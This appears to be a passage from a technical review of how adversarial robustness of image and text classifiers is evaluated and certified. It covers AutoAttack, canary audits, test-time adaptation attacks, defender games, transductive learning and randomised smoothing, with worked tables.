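| 8/255 | 30.4 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
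| 16/255 | 64.7 | 0 | 100 | 99.5 |
| 64/255 | 64.5 | 0 | 100 | 50.0 |
| 255/255 | 64.4 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Two of the cross-entropy results cannot be true worst cases. For the first network, accuracy rises from 16.8% to 64.7% as the limit grows, even though a larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. The second network appears perfectly robust at 255/255, where the attacker could replace an empty bubble with a full one. Evaluators can use both checks on any model that doesn't always give the same answer. Carlini and colleagues provide a longer checklist of common flaws, but describe its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

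These networks had no defence, but ordinary training on an easy task had made them extremely confident. Mahmood and colleagues also warn that a random start does not reliably fix the problem, because the gradient can vanish again after the first step.

Some defences produce the same effect. *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2019) tested a handwritten-digit network trained by defensive distillation, which makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. The network's accuracy was 97.1% under a cross-entropy search and 0% under a margin search.

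Yu and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the largest KL divergence from the clean prediction, which they find by gradient ascent. To keep confidence from distorting the result, they divide all the scores by the largest absolute score before converting them to probabilities. This measure correctly showed that the distilled network was no more robust than an undefended one. It also hardly changed when they multiplied the weights and biases of a network's last layer by 100, which leaves every label the same. However, it doesn't measure the gap between the probabilities the model reports, so it doesn't suit a user who acts on those probabilities.

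### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks with different weaknesses into a standard test, AutoAttack. An input counts as a failure if any of the four attacks causes the model to misclassify it.

Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient ascent that adjust their own step size. They begin with a step of twice the limit and check their progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step and resume from the best point so far. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other targets nine wrong classes in turn, maximising a margin loss divided by the difference between the highest score and the average of the third and fourth highest. Because of this division, multiplying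 all the scores by a constant doesn't change the loss.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, running the model up to 5,000 times per input.

Croce and Hein tested 49 networks from recent papers on defences, not counting those that use randomness. The table gives the accuracy under attack of four CIFAR-10 networks: one by Mądry and colleagues, and three from later papers by Atzmon, Pang, Xiao and their colleagues.

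| Network | Clean | Cross-entropy | Scaled margin | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0% | 0% | 35.8% | 0% | 31.4% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

Cross-entropy alone would have made the Pang network look like the most robust of the four, when it was the weakest. On the Xiao network, FAB found no successful perturbations, and the gradient-free attack was the most effective. Accuracy under the combined attacks is lower than under any single attack because different attacks succeed on different pictures.

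For all but one of the 49 networks, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. The scaled margin attack was the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best attack on the same network, while the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind.

AutoAttack is still the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Croce and Hein recommend it only as a minimum test. A fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses that one designed for a particular defence would find, as the correction to MeanSparse's score showed. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review, calls the state of reliable evaluation "contested and evolving" and notes that even the established training method TRADES can hide gradients at some settings. *Geometry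 Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that results are sensitive to how evaluators configure the attack.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tailored attacks to nine defences that run their own optimisation on each input. They replaced steps that had no usable gradient with similar steps that had one, and averaged gradients over many runs when a defence used randomness. All nine defences were less robust than first reported, and the robustness of one fell from 51.0% to 3.7%.

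One of the errors arose because AutoAttack returns the clean picture when it finds no successful perturbation. The developers of one defence had run AutoAttack on a robust network without the defence and reused the resulting pictures to test the defended version, so most of their "attacked" pictures were clean. When Croce and colleagues repeated this test, the defended network's accuracy was 60.9%. With pictures from a search that kept raising the loss on every input, its accuracy was 52.2%, slightly below the 53.9% of the network without the defence.

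Some defences hold up when evaluators attack them properly. *Keep It Real* (2025) re-tested defences that compress and reconstruct a picture before classifying it. One had looked robust only because it hid its gradients, and it failed against attacks that didn't use them. Another, which reconstructs more realistic pictures, withstood all the attacks. This makes the second defence more credible but doesn't prove that no successful perturbation exists.

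### Planting canaries in the training data

A test score is an average over ordinary inputs, so it can hide a group of unusually fragile ones. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller looked for such inputs by planting some in the training data. They used a reference network to pick CIFAR-10 training pictures that seemed close to a decision boundary. They made each picture a canary by replacing its label with the network's second choice and leaving the picture unchanged. They then trained a new network on the altered data with a standard defence.

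In the main test of ordinary adversarial training, 500 of the training pictures, or 1%, were canaries with false labels. The new network learned the false label for 337 of them. Jung and Szyller then searched for a perturbation within 8/255 that restored the original label, and found one for 307 of the 337, or 91.1%. A conventional attack on the same network succeeded on only 36.8% of the test pictures that the network had classified correctly. For a network trained with TRADES, the success rates were 64.3% and 38.7%, respectively.

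Jung and Szyller conclude that standard tests miss systematic failures. Their audit shows that an average is a poor guide to the most fragile inputs, but not that the test scores were wrong. Accuracy under attack on the ordinary test set was 49.4% without canaries and 51.3% with them. The canaries are deliberately mislabelled, and a network that has memorised a false label for one picture probably still labels many similar ones correctly. When Jung and Szyller picked both the pictures and the false labels at random, the network learned only 15 of the 500, but the search reversed 12 of those. This suggests that the false labels cause much of the fragility, whichever pictures the auditor chooses.

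Each success also has a prediction gap of 1 but a negative excess loss, because the perturbation changes a false label back to the true one. In the same study, two certified defences gave the canaries much weaker guarantees than ordinary pictures, but no search violated a certificate.

### Worst case, random noise or a tolerated share

The worst-case method counts an input as a failure if any allowed perturbation changes its label. An evaluator can instead draw perturbations of a given size at random and measure the share that change the label. The average of these shares over all inputs is the risk from random noise. A compromise is to count an input as a failure only if its share exceeds a small threshold. The table applies all three methods to four invented inputs.

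| Share of perturbations that change the label | Worst case | Random noise | More than 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One in a million | 1 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| 2% | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 40% | 1 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Average | 75% | 10.5% | 50% |

For losses other than 0-1, the equivalent of tolerating 1% is to ignore the largest 1% of gaps for each input and report the largest remaining gap.

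An unsuccessful random test provides evidence, unlike a failed search for the worst case. If 256 random perturbations all leave the label unchanged, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.2% of such perturbations would change it. This bound does not apply to a deliberate attacker, who would look for the exceptions.

Random and worst-case perturbations can give very different results. In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) attacked ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, with a limit of 8/255. A 20-step gradient search changed the label of every picture the network had classified correctly. Rossolini then replaced each successful perturbation with random noise of the same size, tilted slightly towards the direction of the attack by adding a component about a twentieth as long as the noise. On average, 3.1% of these perturbations caused an error.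 With a Euclidean limit of 2, the search again succeeded on every picture, and the tilted noise caused errors 6.9% of the time.

Weaker attacks can better show how random noise will affect a model. A single-step attack at 8/255 succeeded on 90.9% of the pictures, fewer than the 20-step search, but noise biased towards its perturbations caused errors 14.4% of the time. The 20-step search finds narrow regions of failure that random noise would rarely hit. Measuring random perturbations therefore suits someone worried about a noisy camera, while someone facing a deliberate attacker needs the worst case. The tolerated share is useful for a system that can survive occasional failures, if nobody is choosing the perturbations.

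### Attackers who do not know the true label

Most evaluations let the attacker maximise the loss against the true label, which a real attacker may not know. Not knowing the label matters little for a fixed classifier, because the attacker can instead use the model's clean prediction, which is the true label for every input the model gets right. If the attacker changes every prediction that can be changed, the error is at least the robust error minus the clean error. For the vision transformer of Wu and colleagues, the most robust CIFAR-10 network discussed earlier, the error is at least 20.8% without labels, compared with 25.0% when the attacker knows them.

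Labels seem to matter more when the model keeps learning during use. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* (Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues, 2025) studies models that adjust themselves to each incoming batch of unlabelled pictures. The attacker perturbs 40 pictures in a batch of 200 to make the model misclassify the other 160. Those 160 pictures do not change, so the harm comes entirely from the change in the model, and a prediction gap has to compare the model's predictions on them with and without the attack. The table gives the error on the untouched pictures for one adaptation method, across three collections of artificially degraded pictures.

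| Pictures | No attack | Earlier attack, true labels | Earlier attack, predicted labels | New attack, no true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 20.0% | 34.1% | 21.0% | 38.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 51.4% | 64.2% | 52.2% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet-C | 43.8% | 51.5% | 46.3% | 51.1% |

On CIFAR-10-C, the earlier attack added 14 points of error when it used true labels but only 1 point when it used the model's own predictions, many of which were wrong on these degraded pictures. Rifat and colleagues conclude that assuming access to labels had overstated the threat from this attack. But their own attack, which needs no true labels, did more damage on CIFAR-10-C than the earlier attack did with them, and nearly as much on the other two datasets. The models had looked safe from attackers without labels only because nobody had yet tried a suitable attack. The new attack pushes the network's internal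 representation of each untouched picture away from the average for its predicted class and towards the average for the whole batch, which makes the classes harder to tell apart.

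## Why a defender who never sees the clean input needs the gap

Every search in the previous section starts from the clean input, which a defender in a real attack does not have. A mail server that receives a perturbed file $x'$ can act on $f(x')$, replace it with another answer, abstain and pass the file to a person, or raise an alarm. Which of these it should do depends on the clean prediction $f(x)$.

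In an invented example, a filter counts the suspicious features in each file. Clean files have between 1 and 6 suspicious features, and the filter labels a file "malicious" if it has 4 or more. An attacker can raise or lower the count by 1. The filter has labelled a received file "harmless", and the table lists the loss from each option.

| Option | Clean prediction was "harmless" | Clean prediction was "malicious" |
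|---|---|---|
| Act on the label and deliver the file | 0 | 100 |
| Correct the label and block the file | 10 | 0 |
| Abstain and pass the file to a person | 2 | 2 |
| Raise an alarm | 4 | 1 |

The table uses the clean prediction as the right answer, so it omits any mistakes the filter makes without an attacker. An alarm does less harm after a real attack because the investigation may catch the attacker.

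Let $p$ be the probability that the clean prediction was "malicious". Delivering the file costs $100p$ on average and is the cheapest option when $p$ is below 2%. Passing the file to a person is cheapest between 2% and 67%, raising an alarm between 67% and 86%, and blocking the file above 86%. Since the received file is labelled "harmless", $p$ is also the expected prediction gap under the 0-1 loss, so the defender needs some estimate of that gap to choose well.

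### What the received input leaves open

Suppose the received file has a count of 3. The original may have had 2, 3 or 4. If it had 2 or 3, the clean prediction was "harmless" and the gap is 0. If it had 4, the gap is 1. The defender cannot distinguish these cases using $x'$ and $f$ alone, because $x'$ is the same in all of them.

The three candidates make up the inverse set,

$$B^{-1}(x') = \{x : x' \in B(x)\}.$$

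For a received count of 2, the inverse set is {1, 2, 3}, and the filter labels all three "harmless". The gap is 0 whichever count was the original, so the defender doesn't need to know which it was. This depends on the loss. If the filter also reported a probability that rises with the count, the probabilities at 1 and 3 would differ, and the defender wouldn't know the gap in total variation.

Such unanimous inverse sets are probably rare for undefended image networks. Under a distance limit, the inverse set is the region within that distance of $x'$, and Rossolini's gradient search found an image with a different label within 8/255 of every starting image.

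### A bound, an expectation and a rate

A defender can estimate the gap in several ways. The worst-case bound for a single input is

$$\max_{x \in B^{-1}(x')} \ell\big(f(x), f(x')\big).$$

It assumes only that the defender has the right inverse set, and it suits decisions where one mistake would be unacceptable. The expected gap averages over the same candidates:

$$\sum_{x \in B^{-1}(x')} P(x \mid x')\, \ell\big(f(x), f(x')\big), \qquad P(x \mid x') \propto P(x)\, P(x' \mid x).$$

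$P(x)$ is how common each clean input $x$ is, and $P(x' \mid x)$ is how often senders turn $x$ into $x'$. The defender needs beliefs about both to choose the option with the lowest expected loss for the file at hand.

The share of predictions that attackers change over many inputs is easier to measure, because an evaluator can do it in advance with the clean and perturbed versions of each input. If future files and attackers resemble the ones in the test, a company can use this rate to decide whether to deploy the filter, or how many people to hire to check files.

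Suppose that out of every 100 clean files, 30 have a count of 1, 25 a count of 2, 15 a count of 3, and 10 each a count of 4, 5 and 6. Only the senders of files with a count of 4 attack, and they lower the count to 3.

| | All these senders attack | One in fifty attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case gap for a received count of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected gap for a received count of 3 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Share of all predictions changed | 10% | 0.2% |

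With the costs above, the defender should pass a file received with a count of 3 to a person if all these senders attack, but deliver it if only one in fifty does. The worst-case bound is the same in both cases. The overall rate is also a poor guide to any single file. When it is 10%, the chance of a changed prediction is 40% for files received with a count of 3 and zero for all others.

### Four best replies to one input

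Even when the defender's beliefs about the clean prediction are exact, the best reply depends on the loss function. Suppose a model predicts how many days late a supplier will deliver, and the supplier may have tampered with the data to look punctual. The model predicts 0 days from the data it receives. The defender believes the clean prediction was 0, 2 or 12 days, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The table shows the average loss for four possible replies, with the largest possible error for each in the last column.

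| Reply | 0-1 loss | Absolute loss | Squared loss | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 3.70 | 37.4 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 3.30 | 26.6 | 10 |
| 3.7 | 1.00 | 4.15 | 23.7 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 5.30 | 29.0 | 6 |

Each reply is the best in one column. Under 0-1 loss, the best reply is the most probable value, 0. Under absolute loss it is the median, 2, and under squared loss it is the mean, 3.7. If only the worst case counts, the best reply is 6, halfway between the extremes, and it would still be 6 if the probability of 12 days fell to one in a million.

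The top row gives the expected loss from keeping the model's answer, so it is also the expected prediction gap. Correcting the answer reduces the expected loss by 37% under squared loss, by 11% under absolute loss and not at all under 0-1 loss. The choice of loss function also affects whether to abstain. If phoning the supplier would settle the matter and is as bad as an absolute error of 3.5 days, phoning is better than keeping the answer of 0 but worse than replying 2.

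### A game over corrupted inputs

Beliefs about attackers go out of date when attackers respond to the defence. If the mail server delivers every file with a count of 3 because attacks are rare, more senders will lower their counts to 3. In *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015) therefore look for the reply that does best against the worst possible attacker.

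They set the problem up as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. The attacker sees a randomly drawn clean input and sends the defender one of at most $m$ perturbed versions. The defender sees only that version and answers with a number between 0 and 1. The loss is the absolute difference between that number and the clean input's true label, which is 0 or 1. In what they call the inference setting, the defender knows the inverse sets and how common each clean input is, and can look up any clean input's label.

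A defender can also get the model's prediction on any candidate by running the model. The results therefore still hold when the clean prediction replaces the true label. The value of the game is then the smallest average gap that a defender can guarantee between its reply and the clean prediction.

To solve the game, Feige and colleagues connect two clean inputs if the inputs have different labels and the attacker can turn both into the same received input. In the filter example, the connected pairs of counts are 2 and 4, 3 and 4, and 3 and 5.

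The attacker pairs connected files and sends both members of a pair in the same form, so any answer is wrong for one of them. Out of 100 files, the attacker can force 20 errors by pairing the ten 4s with ten of the 2s and sending them all as 3s, then pairing the ten 5s with ten of the 3s and sending them all as 4s.

The defender chooses some clean inputs to give up on, including at least one from every connected pair, and ignores them when interpreting a received file. The remaining candidates always agree on a label. Here, the defender gives up the fewest files, 20, by choosing counts 4 and 5. Feige and colleagues prove that the two totals (in graph theory, a maximum fractional matching and a minimum-weight vertex cover) are always equal, so neither side can do better. They also prove that the defender does not need to randomise.

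This defender labels a file malicious only when the received count is 5 or more. The table compares that threshold with others, and its last column shows the method adapted to the penalties in the first table, where missing a malicious file is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

| Answer "malicious" from a count of | Worst-case loss per 100 files, equal costs | Worst-case loss, missed file costs 10 |
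|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 (the filter's own rule) | 25 | 115 |
| 5 | 20 | 200 |

If all errors are weighted equally, the defender should be more lenient than the filter, but with realistic weights the defender should be stricter. When nobody attacks, the lenient rule gets all ten 4s wrong and the strict rule gets all fifteen 3s wrong, while the filter's own rule would match every clean prediction. The zero-sum assumption also overstates the strict rule's loss, because it includes an attacker who raises the counts of harmless files to get them blocked, which a malware author has no reason to do. Without such attacks, the strict rule's loss is 15.

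Solving the game for every possible input would usually take far too long. Feige and colleagues give an algorithm that computes the reply to one received input at a time, and its running time grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of possible inputs. But the constants in that running time depend on how many clean inputs each possible input is connected to, and for CIFAR-10 images that number is far too large for the method to be practical.

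In *Robust Probabilistic Inference*, also published in 2015, Mansour, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz present a related game. Their attacker chooses from a list of modification rules, such as "lower every count by 1". Given a program for probabilistic inference without an attacker, they find a near-optimal reply in time polynomial in the number of observations and rules. Feige and colleagues point out that this attacker is weaker because it chooses a rule before seeing the clean input. Expressing their own attacker in the same form would take a separate rule for every combination of choices, which is already $3^6 = 729$ rules for the six counts in the filter.

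Feige and colleagues also study a learning setting, where the defender has only a sample of labelled clean inputs and must choose from a limited family of models. Their algorithm trains a series of models, each giving more weight to the perturbed versions the previous one got wrong, and averages them. The sample size needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable error grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon^4$. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) reduces this to $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving $\epsilon$ takes 4 times as much data instead of 16, though the bound also grows with the number of perturbed versions. The paper also extends the results to many classes and to numerical predictions under absolute and squared loss.

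### Defenders who adapt to a whole batch

Some defenders receive many inputs at once and can adjust the model to the batch before answering, which researchers call transductive learning. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) prove in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* that this can help. Their defender has labelled training examples and an unlabelled, perturbed test batch of the same size. It looks for a model that is right on the training data and gives each perturbed test input the same label as everything in its inverse set. That set includes the clean original, so such a model has a prediction gap of zero on the whole batch, even though the defender has never seen a clean test input.

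Such a model may not exist. Two clean inputs can lead to the same received input if they are within twice the attacker's distance limit of each other, so Montasser and colleagues have to assume that some model in the family is right, with a constant label, out to twice the limit. The error on the batch is then at most

$$\frac{d \log_2(2n) + \log_2(1/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability $1 - \delta$, where $n$ is the size of the batch and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of models is. For $d = 10$, 10,000 inputs and 99% confidence, the limit is 1.5%. The best guarantees they knew of for a fixed model needed an amount of data that grows exponentially with $d$. The batch helps because the attacker must commit to perturbations of all the inputs before the defender picks a model. The guarantee covers the error rate over the batch, and any particular answer may still be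 wrong.

A defender who moves last can always ignore the batch and use a fixed model, so the option to adapt never makes the best achievable result worse. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, construct problems where adapting helps a lot. In one, every fixed model has an error of at least 49.5%, while a defender who adapts can keep the error to 1%.

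Practical defences have mostly not delivered this advantage. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack on defenders that adapt their models. The attacker simulates the defence, collects the adapted models it produces, and searches for one perturbed batch that fools them all. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255 for two published defences, RMC and DENT, and for the paper's own method, which trains a new robust network for every batch.

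| Defence | Fixed robust network | Adapted, under AutoAttack | Adapted, under the strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, retrains on examples similar to the input | 44.3% | 77.9% | 39.6% |
| DENT, adjusts the network to be more confident | 58.0% | 78.8% | 59.3% |
| New network for every batch | 45.3% | 72.1% | 54.1% |

AutoAttack, which suits fixed models, made all three look far better than they were. RMC was worse than no adaptation. Training a new network still gave a gain of about 9 points, apparently because the defender draws the random numbers for training after the attacker has committed to a batch, but few services could practically do this for every batch. Croce and colleagues tested nine adaptive defences and found that none clearly improved on fixed models, four weakened the robust network they started from, and the slowest took 518 times as long to answer.

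The same 2022 paper uses pictures of traffic signs to test a defender who can abstain. The defence missed some perturbations that people would hardly notice, and these caused errors. It also rejected every picture in a set with harmless changes, such as slightly higher brightness.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) presents a defence that withstands perturbations computed on a different network, but describes an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it as an unsolved challenge. Updating a model at test time also gives attackers a new target. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that steers these updates so that only inputs carrying the attacker's trigger get the wrong label, which makes the attack harder to notice.

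Theoretical support is stronger for computing after the input arrives. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study a defender who publishes a model, receives a batch of inputs from an attacker who has examined the model, and then computes further before answering. The defender may also flag inputs, and succeeds either by answering mostly correctly or by flagging the attacker's batch at a noticeably different rate from an ordinary batch. Under cryptographic assumptions, this defender succeeds on some specially constructed tasks, with many valid answers per question, where every fixed model with the same training budget fails.

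### Why not just train a robust model?

If no perturbation available to the attacker could change a model's prediction, the gap would always be zero and the defender could act on $f(x')$. Training such a model is the obvious alternative to estimating the gap, and robust models have improved a lot. The seven fixed networks that Chen, Wu and colleagues used to test DENT failed on 42% to 60% of CIFAR-10 images under AutoAttack, while the vision transformer of Wu, Song and colleagues fails on 25.0%.

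But an attacker can still change at least a fifth of the model's predictions, and the defender does not know which ones. The failure rate is also specific to one set of images and one limit on the attacker. Better training shrinks the gap on average, so the defender can act on more predictions, but the defender still has to decide when to abstain or raise an alarm.

Even where the model is robust, the defender may be unable to tell. An attacker cannot change the filter's prediction for clean files with a count of 1, 2, 5 or 6, which are 75 of every 100. But if an attacker raises a 2 to a 3, the label stays "harmless" and the defender cannot rule out an original count of 4, which the filter labels differently. The whole inverse set is certain to agree, whatever the attacker does, only if the prediction is constant within twice the attacker's reach of the clean input. This holds only for files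 with a count of 1 or 6, which are 40 of every 100.

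## Bounding the gap from the received input alone

A defender who sees only the received input $x'$ can still bound the gap between $f(x')$ and the prediction on the clean input. The defender certifies $x'$ over its whole inverse set, which contains every input that could have been perturbed into $x'$. Because the clean input is in that set, the gap can be no larger than the largest loss between $f(x')$ and the prediction on any input in the set.

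For the linear model with weights (3, −1) and a limit of 0.1 on each coordinate, the same formula as before shows that the clean prediction lies within 0.4 of the received one. For the file filter, the defender can list the candidates. Deep image networks have no such formula and too many candidates to list.

### Which way the attack runs

Distance is symmetric, so if $x'$ is within 0.14 of $x$, then $x$ is within 0.14 of $x'$. The inverse set is therefore a ball of the same radius around the received input, and the defender can use an ordinary certificate unchanged.

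Many other attacks are one-way. Suppose a spammer may insert up to two tokens (words or pieces of words) into a message, and the defender receives ten tokens. The original must be the received message with at most two tokens deleted, so there are at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 candidates, and the defender can run the model on all of them. The spammer had far more options, since an eight-token message has more than 100 billion versions with up to two insertions from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A defender who certified the received message against further insertions would be checking the wrong set, because the original can't be longer than the received message.

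Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, state the general rule that the inverse of inserting up to $r$ tokens is deleting up to $r$, and vice versa. Edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions together, is symmetric, so it is its own inverse. Listing every possible original works only for short messages and few edits. A 200-token message that includes five inserted tokens has up to 2.5 billion possible originals.

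### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier with one that cannot change quickly. The defender does the following:

1. Make many copies of the received image and add fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value.
2. Run the classifier on a small batch of copies, say 50, and take the most common label as the prediction.
3. Run it on a larger batch, say 1,950, and count how often that label appears.
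4. Use the count to estimate $p$, the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, with an allowance for sampling error.
5. Calculate the lowest value this probability could have had at the clean input. If it is above one half, return the label. Otherwise, abstain.

The calculation in step 5 requires no knowledge of the network. Suppose the attacker moved the image by a distance $r$. The noisy copies of $x'$ and $x$ then form two overlapping clouds with centres $r$ apart. The classifier gives the label to some region that holds a share $p$ of the received cloud, and the defender wants to know the smallest share of the clean cloud that region could hold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about hypothesis tests, the worst region consists of the points most typical of the received cloud relative to the clean one. For Gaussian noise, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary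 at right angles to the line from $x'$ to $x$.

Let $t$ be the distance along that line from $x'$ towards $x$, and let $\Phi$ again be the cumulative probability of a standard normal variable. The region where $t \leq \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ holds exactly a share $p$ of the received cloud. The clean cloud has its centre at $t = r$, so its share is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$. A region on the opposite side gives the upper limit, and together

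$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) \;\leq\; p_{\text{clean}} \;\leq\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

With noise of 0.5 and a probability of 0.80 at $x'$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 0.842. A distance limit of 0.14 means it can shift by up to 0.28 in either direction. The table gives the resulting ranges and, for two classes, the largest possible gap under three losses.

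| Distance limit | Clean probability | 0-1 loss | Total variation | KL, clean to perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.713 to 0.869 | 0 | 0.087 | 0.022 |
| 0.25 | 0.634 to 0.910 | 0 | 0.166 | 0.074 |
| 0.50 | 0.437 to 0.967 | 1 | 0.363 | 0.318 |

At a perturbation limit of 0.14, the label is safe because its probability at the clean input was at least 0.713. At a limit of 0.50, the lower bound on that probability is below one half, so a defender who needs the label has to abstain. The bound equals one half when the limit is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p) = 0.42$, the certified radius.

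A defender who needs the probability itself can use the same range to bound the gap in total variation, which is at most 0.087 at the smallest limit and 0.363 at the largest. Even the larger bound may be good enough for a rough forecast. But someone who acts only when the probability is above 75% gets no guarantee at any of these limits, even when the label is certified, because every range in the table includes 75%.

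The formula requires the exact value of $p$, but the defender can only estimate it from a sample of copies. If 80% of 1,950 copies get the label and the defender wants 99.9% confidence, the safe value for $p$ is about 0.77, and the lower end at a limit of 0.14 drops from 0.713 to about 0.68. With only ten copies, the safe value is at most 0.501 even if all ten get the label, so smoothing needs many copies and a lot of computation.

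The bound also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the defender has to deploy that classifier and accept its mistakes. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, found that smoothing is effective only if the developer trains the network on noisy inputs. They proved that above a critical noise level, this training rules out some classifiers that could otherwise fit the training data perfectly. More noise gives larger certified radii but can lower accuracy.

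Other certificates avoid repeated runs by tracking how far a change in the input can spread through the network, but they restrict the network's design. For input changes of up to about 0.14 on ImageNet, the best such method listed by Zargarbashi and colleagues correctly labels and certifies 41.2% of images. Smoothing an ordinary network reached 56.1%, though the two results come from different networks.

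For text, the noise can consist of deleting tokens at random, and the direction of the attack then matters. Suppose the noise deletes each token with a probability of 0.9, and 90% of the noisy copies of a message get the label "harmless". If the attacker may have inserted two tokens, the noise removes both of them in 81% of copies, and what is left is a typical noisy copy of the original. At worst, the other 19% got the label only because of the attack, so the clean probability is at least (0.90 − 0.19)/0.81 = 0.88. If the attacker may instead have deleted two tokens, the noise cannot bring them back, and the clean probability could be as low as 0.81 × 0.90 = 0.73. (Zargarbashi and colleagues attach these formulas to the opposite operations, so their results for news articles with inserted tokens appear to hold for deleted tokens instead.)

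### What benchmark tables certify

Published tables of certified accuracy use the same mathematics, but the evaluator starts with a clean test image and its true label. The evaluator counts the image if the model provably gives that label on every image in the allowed set. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) defines the score this way. A defender has no label, and the attacker may already have altered the image at the centre of the certificate.

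A certificate on $x'$ therefore proves less than a table might suggest. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe it as the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, which exists for attacked inputs as well as clean ones. If any attack stayed within the assumed limit, the certificate proves that it did not change the prediction, but not that the prediction is right or that there was no attack. Their extreme example is a classifier that certifies every input because it always gives the same answer.

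The tables also overstate how often a defender under attack will get a certificate, because an attacker who cannot change a label can still prevent the defender from certifying it, as with the file filter. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) proposes certifying clean test images at twice the limit. This works for smoothing because moving an input by $r$ reduces its certified radius by at most $r$.

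For example, Zargarbashi and colleagues tested a smoothed ImageNet network that certified 64.9% of clean pictures at a distance of 0.25 and 54.7% at 0.50. If the attacker's real limit is 0.25, the defender can expect certificates for 64.9% of pictures when nobody attacks, and for at least 54.7% whatever the attacker does, apart from sampling error.

### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

Running a network 2,000 times for each picture is too slow for many services. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of those runs with a proxy, a quick test that approves or rejects each prediction. They limit its false-approval rate, the probability that an input's prediction has changed and the proxy approves it anyway:

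$$\Pr\big[f(x') \neq f(x) \ \text{and the proxy approves } x'\big] \leq \alpha$$

This is the average prediction gap under the 0-1 loss, with rejected inputs counting as zero. It does not depend on the true answer, so the defender can calibrate the proxy on unlabelled clean data.

Calibration uses a few hundred clean inputs like those the service will receive. The defender runs the full smoothing certificate on each one. An input that passes cannot lead to a false approval, because no allowed perturbation changes its prediction. The defender then adds noise once to every input, records the probability the network gives the predicted label, and looks for the lowest approval threshold at which few of the uncertified inputs would be approved.

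"Few" has to mean a share below $\alpha$, because an attacker can raise the chance of approval. By the smoothing formula, with noise of 0.5, a distance limit of 0.14 and $\alpha$ at 5%, the share on clean inputs must stay below $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) - 0.28)$, or 2.7%. In deployment, the defender still needs 50 runs to get the label, but only one more to decide whether to approve it.

The table shows results for an ImageNet network with a target of 5%. The last column is the share of all pictures that passed the proxy but failed the full certificate.

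| Distance limit | Certified by smoothing, 1,950 runs | Approved by proxy, one run | Approved by proxy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.06% | 56.11% | 2.29% |
| 0.25 | 64.91% | 46.29% | 1.25% |
| 0.50 | 54.65% | 29.01% | 0.26% |
| 0.75 | 45.54% | none | – |

At a limit of 0.14, the proxy keeps most of the approvals with a small fraction of the computation. The error of 2.29% is an upper estimate, since the full certificate also rejects some pictures that no attack could change. A defender can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects a picture, which raised the approved share to 72.35% and took an average of 779 runs per decision.

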